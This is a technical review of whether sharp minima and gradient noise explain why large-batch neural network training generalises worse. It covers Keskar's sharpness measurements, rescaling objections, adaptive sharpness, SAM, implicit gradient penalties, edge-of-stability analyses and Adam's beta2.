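- Training with large batches ends in sharper minima than training with small batches.
- A network at a sharper minimum does worse on new data.
- Therefore large batches do worse on new data.

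Sharp minima explain the gap only if sharpness causes poor test results. If large batches produced sharp minima and poor test results separately, the two would occur together even though neither caused the other.

### Why a sharp minimum might do worse

The test set contains different examples from the training set, so the minimum of its loss is in a slightly different place. Suppose the training loss along one direction is ½Sx², where S is the curvature, and the test loss is the same curve moved sideways by 0.1. Training ends at x = 0, where the test loss is ½S × 0.1², or 0.005S. This is 0.05 if S = 10 and 5 if S = 1,000.

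Keskar and colleagues also give an argument from information theory. Rounding the weights at a flat minimum barely changes the loss, so they need only a few digits of precision. In theory, models that take fewer bits to describe generalise better.

The sideways-shift argument assumes that the test loss shifts by the same distance whatever the curvature, which need not be true. Suppose a model predicts everyone's height with a single number θ, and the average height is 170 cm in the training data and 171 cm in the test data. With the loss ½(θ − height)² in centimetres, the curvature is 1, the minimum moves by 1, and the mismatch adds ½ to the test loss. If θ is in metres and the loss is still in squared centimetres, the curvature is 10,000 but the minimum moves by only 0.01, so the mismatch still adds ½. Changing the units of the weights can therefore change the curvature without changing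 the test loss.

### Keskar's measurements

The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was too expensive for Keskar and colleagues to compute, so they measured how far the training loss can rise near the solution. Each weight w could move by up to 0.001(|w| + 1) in either direction. They searched this box for the highest loss and defined sharpness as

100 × (highest loss − loss at the solution) / (1 + loss at the solution)

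They found the following values for the six networks of the previous section:

| Network and data | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch | Ratio | Large-batch gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.23 | 205 | 167 | 0.22 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 1.39 | 311 | 223 | 4.57 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 28.6 | 707 | 25 | 2.78 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 8.7 | 925 | 107 | 1.98 |
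| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 29.9 | 259 | 9 | 3.13 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 12.8 | 422 | 33 | 5.27 |

A sharpness of 707 means that tiny changes to the weights raised the loss from near zero to about 7, whereas random guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3. A few unusual directions could produce such values on their own, and Keskar and colleagues found that the loss rose steeply in only about 5% of the space. But when they searched only 100 random directions, the large-batch solutions were still 12 to 84 times sharper than the small-batch ones.

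This is strong evidence that large batches led to sharper minima in their set-up, which used the same learning rate at both batch sizes. The evidence that sharpness caused the gap is weaker. On MNIST the large-batch solution was 167 times sharper and lost 0.22 points, while on CIFAR-100 the shallow network's was 9 times sharper and lost 3.13. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but Keskar and colleagues also found that remedies such as data augmentation narrowed the gap while the minima stayed relatively sharp.

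### Two sharpness values for one function

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that the sharpness of a network can change without any change in its predictions. The smallest example has two weights, a and b, and predicts abx from an input x. If the only training example is x = 1 with target 1, the loss is

½(ab − 1)²

Any pair with ab = 1 is a minimum. There, the second derivative is b² with respect to a and a² with respect to b, and the mixed derivative is 2ab − 1 = 1. The Hessian therefore has eigenvalues 0 and a² + b². The sharpness, which is the larger eigenvalue, is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Both networks predict x for every input, so they have the same test loss on any data.

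Real networks allow the same operation. The common activation function ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying all the weights into a ReLU layer by 10 and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. Dinh and colleagues proved that almost any minimum of such a network has an equivalent minimum with arbitrarily large sharpness. The same holds for Keskar's measure over the whole box, but they could not prove it for the version with random directions. The volume of the surrounding low-loss region cannot distinguish flat minima from sharp ones either, because it is infinite for every minimum. In the example, the region extends along the curve ab = 1 without end.

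Sharpness in this sense therefore cannot by itself make a network generalise badly. But Dinh and colleagues did not show that training reaches the rescaled solutions, and they accept that, among the minima found in practice, those that generalise well tend to be flatter. The optimiser also restricts which minima training can reach. Gradient descent with η = 0.1 is stable only up to a sharpness of 20, so it can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1).

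### Measures that do not change with rescaling

*ASAM* (2021) introduced adaptive sharpness, which limits each weight's movement to a fraction of its own size. For small movements around a minimum, it is proportional to the largest eigenvalue of a matrix with entries Hᵢⱼ|wᵢ||wⱼ|, where H is the Hessian. In the two-weight example, every entry of this matrix is 1, whichever minimum one picks:

| Weights (a, b) | Sharpness | Keskar's measure | Adaptive sharpness (eigenvalue) |
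|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.0008 | 2 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 0.007 | 2 |
| (1000, 0.001) | 1,000,000 | 50 | 2 |

Adaptive sharpness still depends on the model's confidence. If a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying its final layer by a large number brings both the loss and the adaptive sharpness close to zero without changing any classification. Some researchers therefore divide the network's output scores by their standard deviation before measuring sharpness.

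Early results supported a link between sharpness and test performance. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) points to a 2019 comparison of more than 40 measures, in which sharpness measures were the best predictors of generalisation. That comparison used small image datasets. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested adaptive sharpness on larger models. Their correlation is 1 if every pair of models has the same order by sharpness as by test error, and −1 if every pair has the opposite order:

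- For 56 vision Transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was near zero or negative.
- For 72 versions of CLIP, most of them fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings, sharpness did not predict which had the lowest ImageNet error. On altered images, such as sketches, flatter models did worse.
- For 50 copies of BERT that differed only in the random seed of fine-tuning, the correlation was at most 0.04, even on a test where their error ranged from 45% to 95%.

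They then trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision Transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with a training error of at most 1%. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, flatter networks did better. When they pooled ResNets with different augmentation, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version of the sharpness measure. Many of the vision Transformers had the same test error although their sharpness differed tenfold.

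Runs with higher learning rates ended in flatter minima. High rates often improve accuracy when a ResNet is trained from scratch, so flatter models tend to be more accurate in that setting. But when CLIP is fine-tuned, high rates damage features the model has already learned, so the flatter models do worse on altered images.

Which sharpness measure works can also depend on the data. In a simple linear model, Andriushchenko and colleagues showed that one form of average-case adaptive sharpness is the sum of the absolute weights, and the matching worst-case form is the largest absolute weight. Weights of (1, 0, 0, 0) are flatter than (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) by the average-case measure, with values of 1 and 1.2, but sharper by the worst-case measure, with values of 1 and 0.3. The average-case measure is the better guide to generalisation if only a few features matter, and the worst-case measure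 is better if many do.

In *Rényi Sharpness*, Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025) measure how unevenly the curvature of a single layer is spread over its eigenvalues. Rescaling the layer multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same number, so the measure doesn't change. They report a strong and consistent correlation with generalisation, but adaptive sharpness also looked promising until others tested it on a wider range of models.

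### Batch sizes, optimisers and random seeds

In October 2026, Balsubramani (2026), in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, tested whether the relation depends on what differs between the networks. He trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and measured sharpness as the largest Hessian eigenvalue:

| Runs | Sharpness | Train–test gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, batches of 32 | 94 | 0.229 |
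| ResNet-20, batches of 8,192 | 613 | 0.399 |
| Wide ResNet-28-4, batches of 128 | 9.3 | 0.180 |
| Wide ResNet-28-4, batches of 8,192 | 19.0 | 0.306 |
| Wide ResNets, SGD with momentum or Adam | 9–103 | 0.18–0.32 |
| Wide ResNets, Lion | 0.6–1.7 | 0.52–0.58 |

When only the batch size changed, the large-batch networks were sharper and had a wider train–test gap, as Keskar and colleagues would predict. In the Wide ResNet comparison, the training losses differed by only about 12% on average, so slow training progress explains little of the difference.

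When the optimiser changed, flatter minima went with wider generalisation gaps, the opposite of what the sharp-minima argument predicts. This reversal depends mostly on Lion, which updates each weight using only the sign of an averaged gradient. Lion reached the flattest minima and had the widest gap. Without it, eight of the nine correlations that Balsubramani computed had the predicted sign, although all nine were too uncertain to rule out zero.

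Lion's minima look flat because Lion fitted the training set most closely, and cross-entropy flattens as a network becomes more confident. With two classes, a network that gives the right answer a probability of 99% has a loss of about 0.01 and a curvature, with respect to its scores, of about 0.02. At 99.99%, both are about 100 times smaller, even if the network classifies new images no better. Extreme confidence also increases the loss from each mistake on the test set, which probably explains why Lion had the widest gap in loss although its test error was no higher than Adam's.

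Across 20 random seeds at one batch size, sharpness and the gap showed no correlation. This is only weak evidence that they are unrelated, because the gap hardly varied between seeds and the test could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.6 or more.

Balsubramani also measured the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs, which rescaling the weights cannot change, but this did not settle the matter either. Across SGD and two momentum methods on ResNet-20, sharper networks had a wider gap with batches of 32, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6. With batches of 8,192 the relationship reversed, with correlations between −0.60 and −0.76. The large-batch runs were still far from fitting their training data after 50 epochs, so their gaps partly reflect how far training had progressed.

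### More data can give sharper minima and better results

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, varied the amount of training data. They moved a network's weights in 500 random directions, recorded how far they could move in each direction before the training loss passed a threshold, and estimated the volume of the basin from these distances. With the amount of data held fixed, training on MNIST with small batches reached larger basins and had better test accuracy, in agreement with Keskar and colleagues.

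They then compared networks trained on 60 MNIST examples with networks trained on all 60,000, and measured both on the loss surface of the 60 examples, which both fit. The network trained on 60,000 examples was in a much smaller basin, but classified 97.7% of test images correctly, compared with 67.5% for the network trained on 60. Networks trained on additional examples with wrong labels were also in small basins, and did badly on test data. A small basin can therefore belong to a network that has learned the task well or to one that has memorised errors.

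Longer training can produce the same reversal. When Fan and colleagues extended training on a modular-arithmetic task from 500 to 5,000 epochs, the training loss hardly changed and the basin shrank steadily, but test accuracy rose sharply. Across 50 networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights, the relation between basin size and accuracy was noisy and depended on the task and dataset size.

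### Cause, marker or by-product

Sharpness measured in the raw weights is not a cause of poor generalisation, because rescaling the weights can change it by any factor without changing the model's predictions. It is a useful marker when two runs differ only in batch size or learning rate and reach a similar training loss. When the runs differ in optimiser or training loss, sharpness is often a by-product of the model's confidence. Flatness that does not depend on rescaling might still improve generalisation, and the best evidence comes from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method designed to find flat regions directly.

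At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance ρ uphill along the gradient, computes a new gradient there, and applies it from the original position. For positive x on the parabola ½Sx², the new gradient is S(x + ρ) instead of Sx, so the extra pull towards the minimum, Sρ, is proportional to the curvature S. SAM and its variants have improved test accuracy on many tasks. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, SAM found larger basins than AdamW, and on MNIST it raised accuracy from 97.7% to 97.8% with all the data and from 67.5% to 67.8% with 60 examples.

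These gains show that seeking flatness can help, but SAM also changes training in other ways. To a first approximation, it adds ρ times the length of the batch gradient to the loss. A similar gradient penalty let full-batch training match SGD in the experiments of Geiping and colleagues, so SAM may work by keeping the gradients of individual batches small. Andriushchenko and colleagues also cite earlier work on the importance of computing SAM's sharpness on a small subset of the training points, which differs from the sharpness of the full training loss.

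Fisher SAM, a variant that measures the uphill step by its effect on the network's predictions, can generalise better than SAM. But in Balsubramani's tests on a logistic-regression problem, its final minima were about as sharp as SAM's or sharper, so flatness alone cannot explain its advantage. SAM also improves training with small batches, so its success would support the sharp-minima explanation of the large-batch gap only if it helped large batches more.

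## Gradient noise as an explanation of the gap

In the sharp-minima argument, gradient noise is the usual explanation for why small batches would lead to flatter minima. The variance of this noise falls as 1/B, where B is the batch size. The noise could push the weights out of sharp minima, act like a penalty added to the loss, or make sharp regions unstable at learning rates where full-batch training would be stable.

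### Diffusion out of sharp valleys

One line of work treats SGD as a particle that slides downhill while random collisions push it about. Its path follows a stochastic differential equation:

dθ = −∇L dt + √(η/B) Σ^(1/2) dW

Here Σ is the covariance of the per-example gradients, dW is the increment of a Wiener process, and one unit of time t is 1/η training steps. For a given loss, the path depends on the learning rate and batch size only through η/B, often called the temperature. The linear scaling rule keeps this ratio fixed.

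The escape argument adds a fact about the noise. For cross-entropy and similar losses, Σ is approximately equal to the Hessian near a minimum, as Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, point out. The noise is therefore strongest along the steepest directions. Consider a valley with curvature S and a barrier of height h around it. If the noise variance equals S throughout the valley, the time needed to get out grows roughly as

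e^(2Bh/(ηS))

For η = 0.01 and h = 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, the escape times are:

| Curvature | B = 10 | B = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | e²⁰, about 490 million | e²⁰⁰ |
| 100 | e², about 7 | e²⁰, about 490 million |

With the small batch, the weights soon leave the sharp valley and stay in the flat one. With the large batch, they stay in whichever valley they reach first.

The equation's assumption about the size of the noise is fairly accurate. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) reports measurements with batches of 32 to 512. On MNIST, the noise differed from its assumed form by less than 1%. On CIFAR-10, the error was below 2% for batches of 128 and 512 but roughly 10% for batches of 32.

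### Where the diffusion equation fails

The equation describes infinitely small steps, so it has no stability threshold. On a parabola with curvature S and constant noise, the variance of the weights under SGD is 1/(1 − ηS/2) times the variance the equation gives. At η = 0.01, where the threshold is 200, this factor is 1.05 for a curvature of 10, 2 for 100 and 20 for 190. Above 200, SGD diverges while the equation still gives a finite variance. Training tends to raise the sharpness towards the threshold, where the equation is least accurate.

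Making the learning rate η smaller does not fix the gradient-noise argument. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that the stochastic differential equation used to model SGD becomes exact only as η goes to zero. With the batch size B fixed, η/B also goes to zero, and the noise disappears.

Another objection is that batches are not independent draws in practice, because most people shuffle the data and use each example once per epoch. If an epoch has three batches with gradients +3, −1 and −2, the gradients sum to zero over the epoch, whereas independent draws could pick +3 three times. To first order in the learning rate η, an epoch of shuffled SGD moves the weights as far as one full-batch step with η multiplied by the number of batches.

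Another problem is that when a network fits every example perfectly, every batch gradient is zero at the minimum, so there is no gradient noise to start an escape.

Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, derived equations that keep the finite step size. They follow the average weights over many training runs and the covariance C of the weights between runs. The average descends

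L + ½ tr(CH)

where H is the Hessian. In one direction, a spread with variance c adds ½cS to the loss, which pushes the average towards flatter places. Unlike in the diffusion equation, the covariance becomes unstable when the curvature reaches 2/η. The equations predicted the average path of small networks better than the usual smooth approximation, but failed when the distribution of the weights was far from a bell curve.

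### The hidden penalty on gradients

A finite step changes where training goes even without noise. Gradient descent uses the slope at the start of each step, although the slope changes along the way. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, looked for a smooth path through the points that gradient descent visits. Following the slope of L continuously for a time η moves the weights by

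−η∇L + ½η²H∇L

plus smaller terms, while gradient descent moves them by −η∇L. To cancel the second term, the smooth path has to descend a slightly different loss, with an extra ½ηH∇L in its gradient. That loss is

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

On a parabola with ηS = 0.2, a gradient-descent step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 0.8. The smooth path multiplies it by 0.819 on the original loss and by 0.803 on the modified one.

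The penalty can lead to flatter minima. In the two-weight model abx from the previous section, where a minimum has sharpness a² + b², the squared gradient is 2(a² + b²) times the loss. Starting from a = 3 and b = 0, gradient descent ends at a sharpness of 9.22 with infinitely small steps, 9.13 with η = 0.1 and 8.38 with η = 0.2. Barrett and Dherin likewise found that larger learning rates led to smaller weights in a similar model. But the penalty does not help gradient descent escape a local minimum, because every local minimum of the original loss is also a local minimum of the modified loss.

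Smith, Dherin and colleagues extended the calculation to shuffled SGD. Over one epoch, each batch gradient responds to the movements that earlier batches caused, but no batch responds to its own step. Averaged over all orders of the batches, this leaves a penalty on each batch's own squared gradient. If the training set has D examples, the average modified loss is

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + ((D − B)/(D − 1)) · η tr(Σ)/(4B)

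The last term penalises disagreement between examples. Take D = 50,000, a squared full gradient of 1 and tr(Σ) = 1,000:

| Batch size | η | Penalty on the full gradient | Penalty on the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.390 | 0.415 |
| 1,024 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.049 |
| 1,024 | 1.6 | 0.400 | 0.383 | 0.783 |
| 50,000 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 |

At the same learning rate, the larger batch reduces the total penalty about eightfold. The linear scaling rule restores the part due to noise, but only if training is stable at the higher rate. This could explain why tuned large-batch training matches small-batch training up to some batch size and then falls behind.

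### Testing the penalty

To test the penalty, Smith, Dherin and colleagues added it explicitly to the loss when training a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with batches of 32 for 6,400 epochs. At a small learning rate of about 0.002, the penalty clearly improved test accuracy. The best penalty coefficient, about 0.016, equalled the best learning rate without the penalty, as the formula predicts. Without the penalty, the learning rate that gave the best test accuracy was 16 times the one that gave the best training accuracy, but the two were the same once the penalty was added.

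They also tested a version of SGD for which diffusion and the penalty lead to different predictions. It takes n steps in a row on the same batch, each with learning rate η/n. To first order, the movement per batch is unchanged, so the diffusion equation is the same and predicts the same test accuracy. The implicit penalty, however, is n times weaker. After 400 epochs, with the learning rate tuned for each n, test accuracy was 93.5% for ordinary SGD and 88.8% for n = 16, although the latter took 16 times as many steps. Tuning the number of epochs as well did not remove the deficit.

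This is good evidence that temperature is not the whole explanation, but weaker evidence for the penalty, because repeating a batch also lowers the largest stable value of η/n. The derivation also requires η times the number of batches per epoch to be small, but that product was about 24 at the best learning rate in the 6,400-epoch experiment. Smith, Dherin and colleagues call the assumption extreme. Their formula cannot describe the oscillations that appear near the stability threshold.

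SAM, which computes each gradient a short distance uphill, provides separate evidence. Luo and colleagues showed that a simplified version of SAM penalises tr(Σ)/m, where m is the number of examples used to compute each uphill step. When the whole dataset is used for that step, the penalty disappears, along with most of SAM's benefit to test accuracy. They also started training at a known bad minimum that SGD struggles to leave at a learning rate of 0.001. With smaller values of m, gradient noise fell further and the weights escaped faster.

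### Instability on individual batches

Batches differ in curvature as well as in gradient, and this can make training unstable even where the full loss is fairly flat. Suppose a single weight x has its minimum at zero on every batch, so there is no gradient noise at that point. Half the batches have curvature 20 and the other half are flat. The full loss has curvature 10, so full-batch gradient descent is stable up to η = 0.2. At η = 0.15, it halves the distance from the minimum at every step. SGD at the same rate leaves x unchanged on the flat batches and multiplies it by −2 on the others, so x grows without limit. SGD is stable here only up to η = 0.1.

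Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, measure this effect with batch sharpness. If g is a batch's gradient and H_B the Hessian of the loss on that batch, batch sharpness is

E[gᵀ H_B g] / E[‖g‖²]

where E is the average over batches. In the example it is 20, and 2/20 gives the correct limit on η. They proved that when batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by more than a small margin, batch gradients grow exponentially on a quadratic approximation of the loss.

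They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a residual network on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with plain SGD. At every batch size, batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and then stayed near that value. Full-batch sharpness stopped rising at the same time but at a lower level, and the smaller the batch, the lower that level was. This could explain Keskar's observation that small batches find flatter minima.

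A ratio can plateau at 2/η even when curvature does not limit training. For example, if the full Hessian replaces H_B and the squared full gradient replaces the denominator, the ratio is close to 2/η whenever noise keeps the weights oscillating, even in a flat valley. To test whether curvature was the limit, Andreyev and Beneventano changed the settings during training. When they cut the batch size, which raises batch sharpness but leaves the full loss surface unchanged, the loss spiked and batch sharpness then settled back near 2/η. When they raised the batch size, the sharpness climbed again.

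Another experiment compared SGD at batch size 16 with full-batch gradient descent plus artificial noise. Random Gaussian noise, whether equal in all directions or matched to SGD's noise in each parameter, did not reproduce SGD's low sharpness. Randomly reweighting the training examples did, because it changes both the gradient and the curvature from step to step. The diffusion equation does not include this variation in curvature.

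### Momentum widens the difference

Averaging over past steps makes the limit depend much more strongly on batch size. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, derived the largest stable learning rate for one weight. If a is the average curvature, s² its variance between batches and μ the momentum, then

1/η_max = a / (2(1 + μ)) + s² / (2a(1 − μ))

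In the example above, a = 10 and s² = 100, which gives:

| | Full batch | Half the batches flat |
|---|---|---|
| No momentum | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Momentum 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.019 |

Momentum cancels the regular oscillations of full-batch training, but it accumulates gradient noise. In their networks, batch sharpness levelled off near 2(1 − μ)/η with small batches and near 2(1 + μ)/η with large ones. They define batch sharpness as the average of a ratio computed for each batch, whereas the earlier paper divides one average by the other. With μ = 0.9, the large-batch level is 19 times the small-batch level. Raising the momentum from 0.9 to 0.95 during a run with batches of 16 caused a loss spike, as the small-batch formula predicts.

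Both papers on batch sharpness used small image classifiers and a squared-error loss. Neither shows that a network held at lower curvature does better on test data. That would depend on whether flatness itself improves generalisation.

### How far the sharpness falls

Batch sharpness marks the limit but does not determine where the full-batch sharpness settles. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derived a formula for that by adding noise to the self-stabilisation mechanism. Let x be the displacement along the sharpest direction and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Three quantities matter:

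- p is the rate at which training raises the sharpness.
- q is the squared length of the sharpness gradient, measured across the sharpest direction. It determines how strongly oscillation lowers the sharpness.
- σ² is the variance of the batch gradient along the sharpest direction.

On average, y rises by ηp per step and falls by ½ηqx². The sharpness is therefore steady only if the average of x² is 2p/q, whatever the noise. That average also has to stay constant from step to step:

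E[x²] = (1 + ηy)² E[x²] + η²σ²

Without noise, y must be zero. With noise, the last term supplies part of the oscillation, so y must be negative to shrink the rest. For small y, the sharpness settles below 2/η by

ηqσ² / (4p)

In the earlier two-parameter valley, ½yx² − 0.02y, with η = 0.1, p is 0.02, q is 1 and the threshold is 20. If the batch gradient along x has variance 1, the formula gives a sharpness about 1.25 below the threshold. A batch 16 times larger reduces the difference to 0.08. The formula holds only for weak noise. At a variance of 4, the noise would produce all the oscillation, and above that there would be no steady state.

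Liao and colleagues tested the formula on networks trained with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.01, where the threshold is 200:

| Network | B = 50 | B = 1,000 | Full batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 190.8 | 207.4 | 207.8 |
| Convolutional | 131 | – | 202 |

For the fully connected network, the difference from full-batch training shrank as B^(−1.27), close to the predicted B^(−1). The measured noise variance fell as B^(−1.21). Drawing batches without replacement probably explains a small part of this faster decline, because it makes the noise fall slightly faster than 1/B when a batch is a fifth of the dataset.

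These tests check how the difference changes with batch size, not its absolute value. The predicted value is sensitive to the measurement of p, so Liao and colleagues rescaled the product qσ² to match the data at B = 50 and found that the prediction then followed the data at the other batch sizes. Andreyev and Beneventano, by contrast, found no single power law in their runs. The formula also attributes the lower sharpness to gradient noise alone, whereas their artificial noise did not lower it. The two findings could be compatible if that artificial noise was too weak along the sharpest direction, but neither paper tests this.

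### Adam's β2 and the batch size

Adam's moving averages add a bias of their own. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) extended the finite-step analysis to Adam and RMSProp. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, then separated the effect of batch noise. They replaced Adam with an update that has no memory plus a correction. With full batches and a tiny ε, the correction acts like a penalty on the sum of the absolute gradient entries, with a strength proportional to

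β1/(1 − β1) − β2/(1 − β2)

The sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries measures how much the loss can rise if every weight moves by the same small amount, much like Keskar's box measure. With β1 = 0.9, the expression is 0 for β2 = 0.9, −10 for 0.95 and −990 for 0.999. A negative penalty favours sharper regions, so full-batch Adam should end in sharper regions when β2 is higher.

Batch noise adds positive terms that also grow with β2. Cattaneo and Shigida calculated that these terms outweigh the others when the batch is smaller than about twice McCandlish and colleagues' simplified noise scale, tr(Σ)/|G|². A higher β2 should then lead to flatter regions when batches are small and sharper ones when they are large.

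They tested this on two language models with β1 = 0.9:

- *Repeated data.* They trained a 55-million-parameter Transformer on WikiText-2, a small text dataset, until it overfitted. At small batch sizes, a higher β2 mostly lowered the best validation perplexity. The trend gradually reversed as batches grew. Sharpness measurements at batch sizes of 64 and 4,096 showed the same reversal.
- *A single pass.* They trained a 280-million-parameter Llama-style model on 25 billion tokens, with 64 or 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens per batch. The effect of β2 on sharpness and validation loss again reversed between the two batch sizes.

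The direction of the effect is better supported than its cause or the point where it reverses. Cattaneo and Shigida dropped several terms and replaced each parameter's noise level with one global average, and they say that the theory predicts directions only. They relate the simplified noise scale to the critical batch size, but Merrill and colleagues found that it predicts that size poorly in language models. A high β2 also helps small batches by averaging the second moment over more data. Both arguments lead to similar β2 settings, so better validation loss alone cannot show that sharpness is responsible.

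### Training without the noise

Full-batch training shows that random batches are not necessary for good test accuracy. The gradient penalty that let Geiping and colleagues match SGD with full batches has the same form as the one Smith, Dherin and colleagues derived for SGD. This penalty uses the differences between blocks of images, so the experiment removes the randomness of SGD but keeps the information that small batches provide about how gradients differ between examples.

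Noise may still be sufficient for a benefit, as Smith and colleagues' 2020 equal-step experiment and the 2021 explicit-penalty runs suggest. But both experiments used image classifiers, and the benefit depended on the amount of noise. In the 2021 runs, test accuracy fell again once the learning rate or the penalty became too large.

The case for gradient noise as an explanation of the gap is weaker for language models that train on the same data more than once, because the structured noise that Min added to the gradient did not consistently help. That noise does not change the batch curvature at each step, so this result does not rule out an effect of that curvature. None of the experiments on batch sharpness used a language model.
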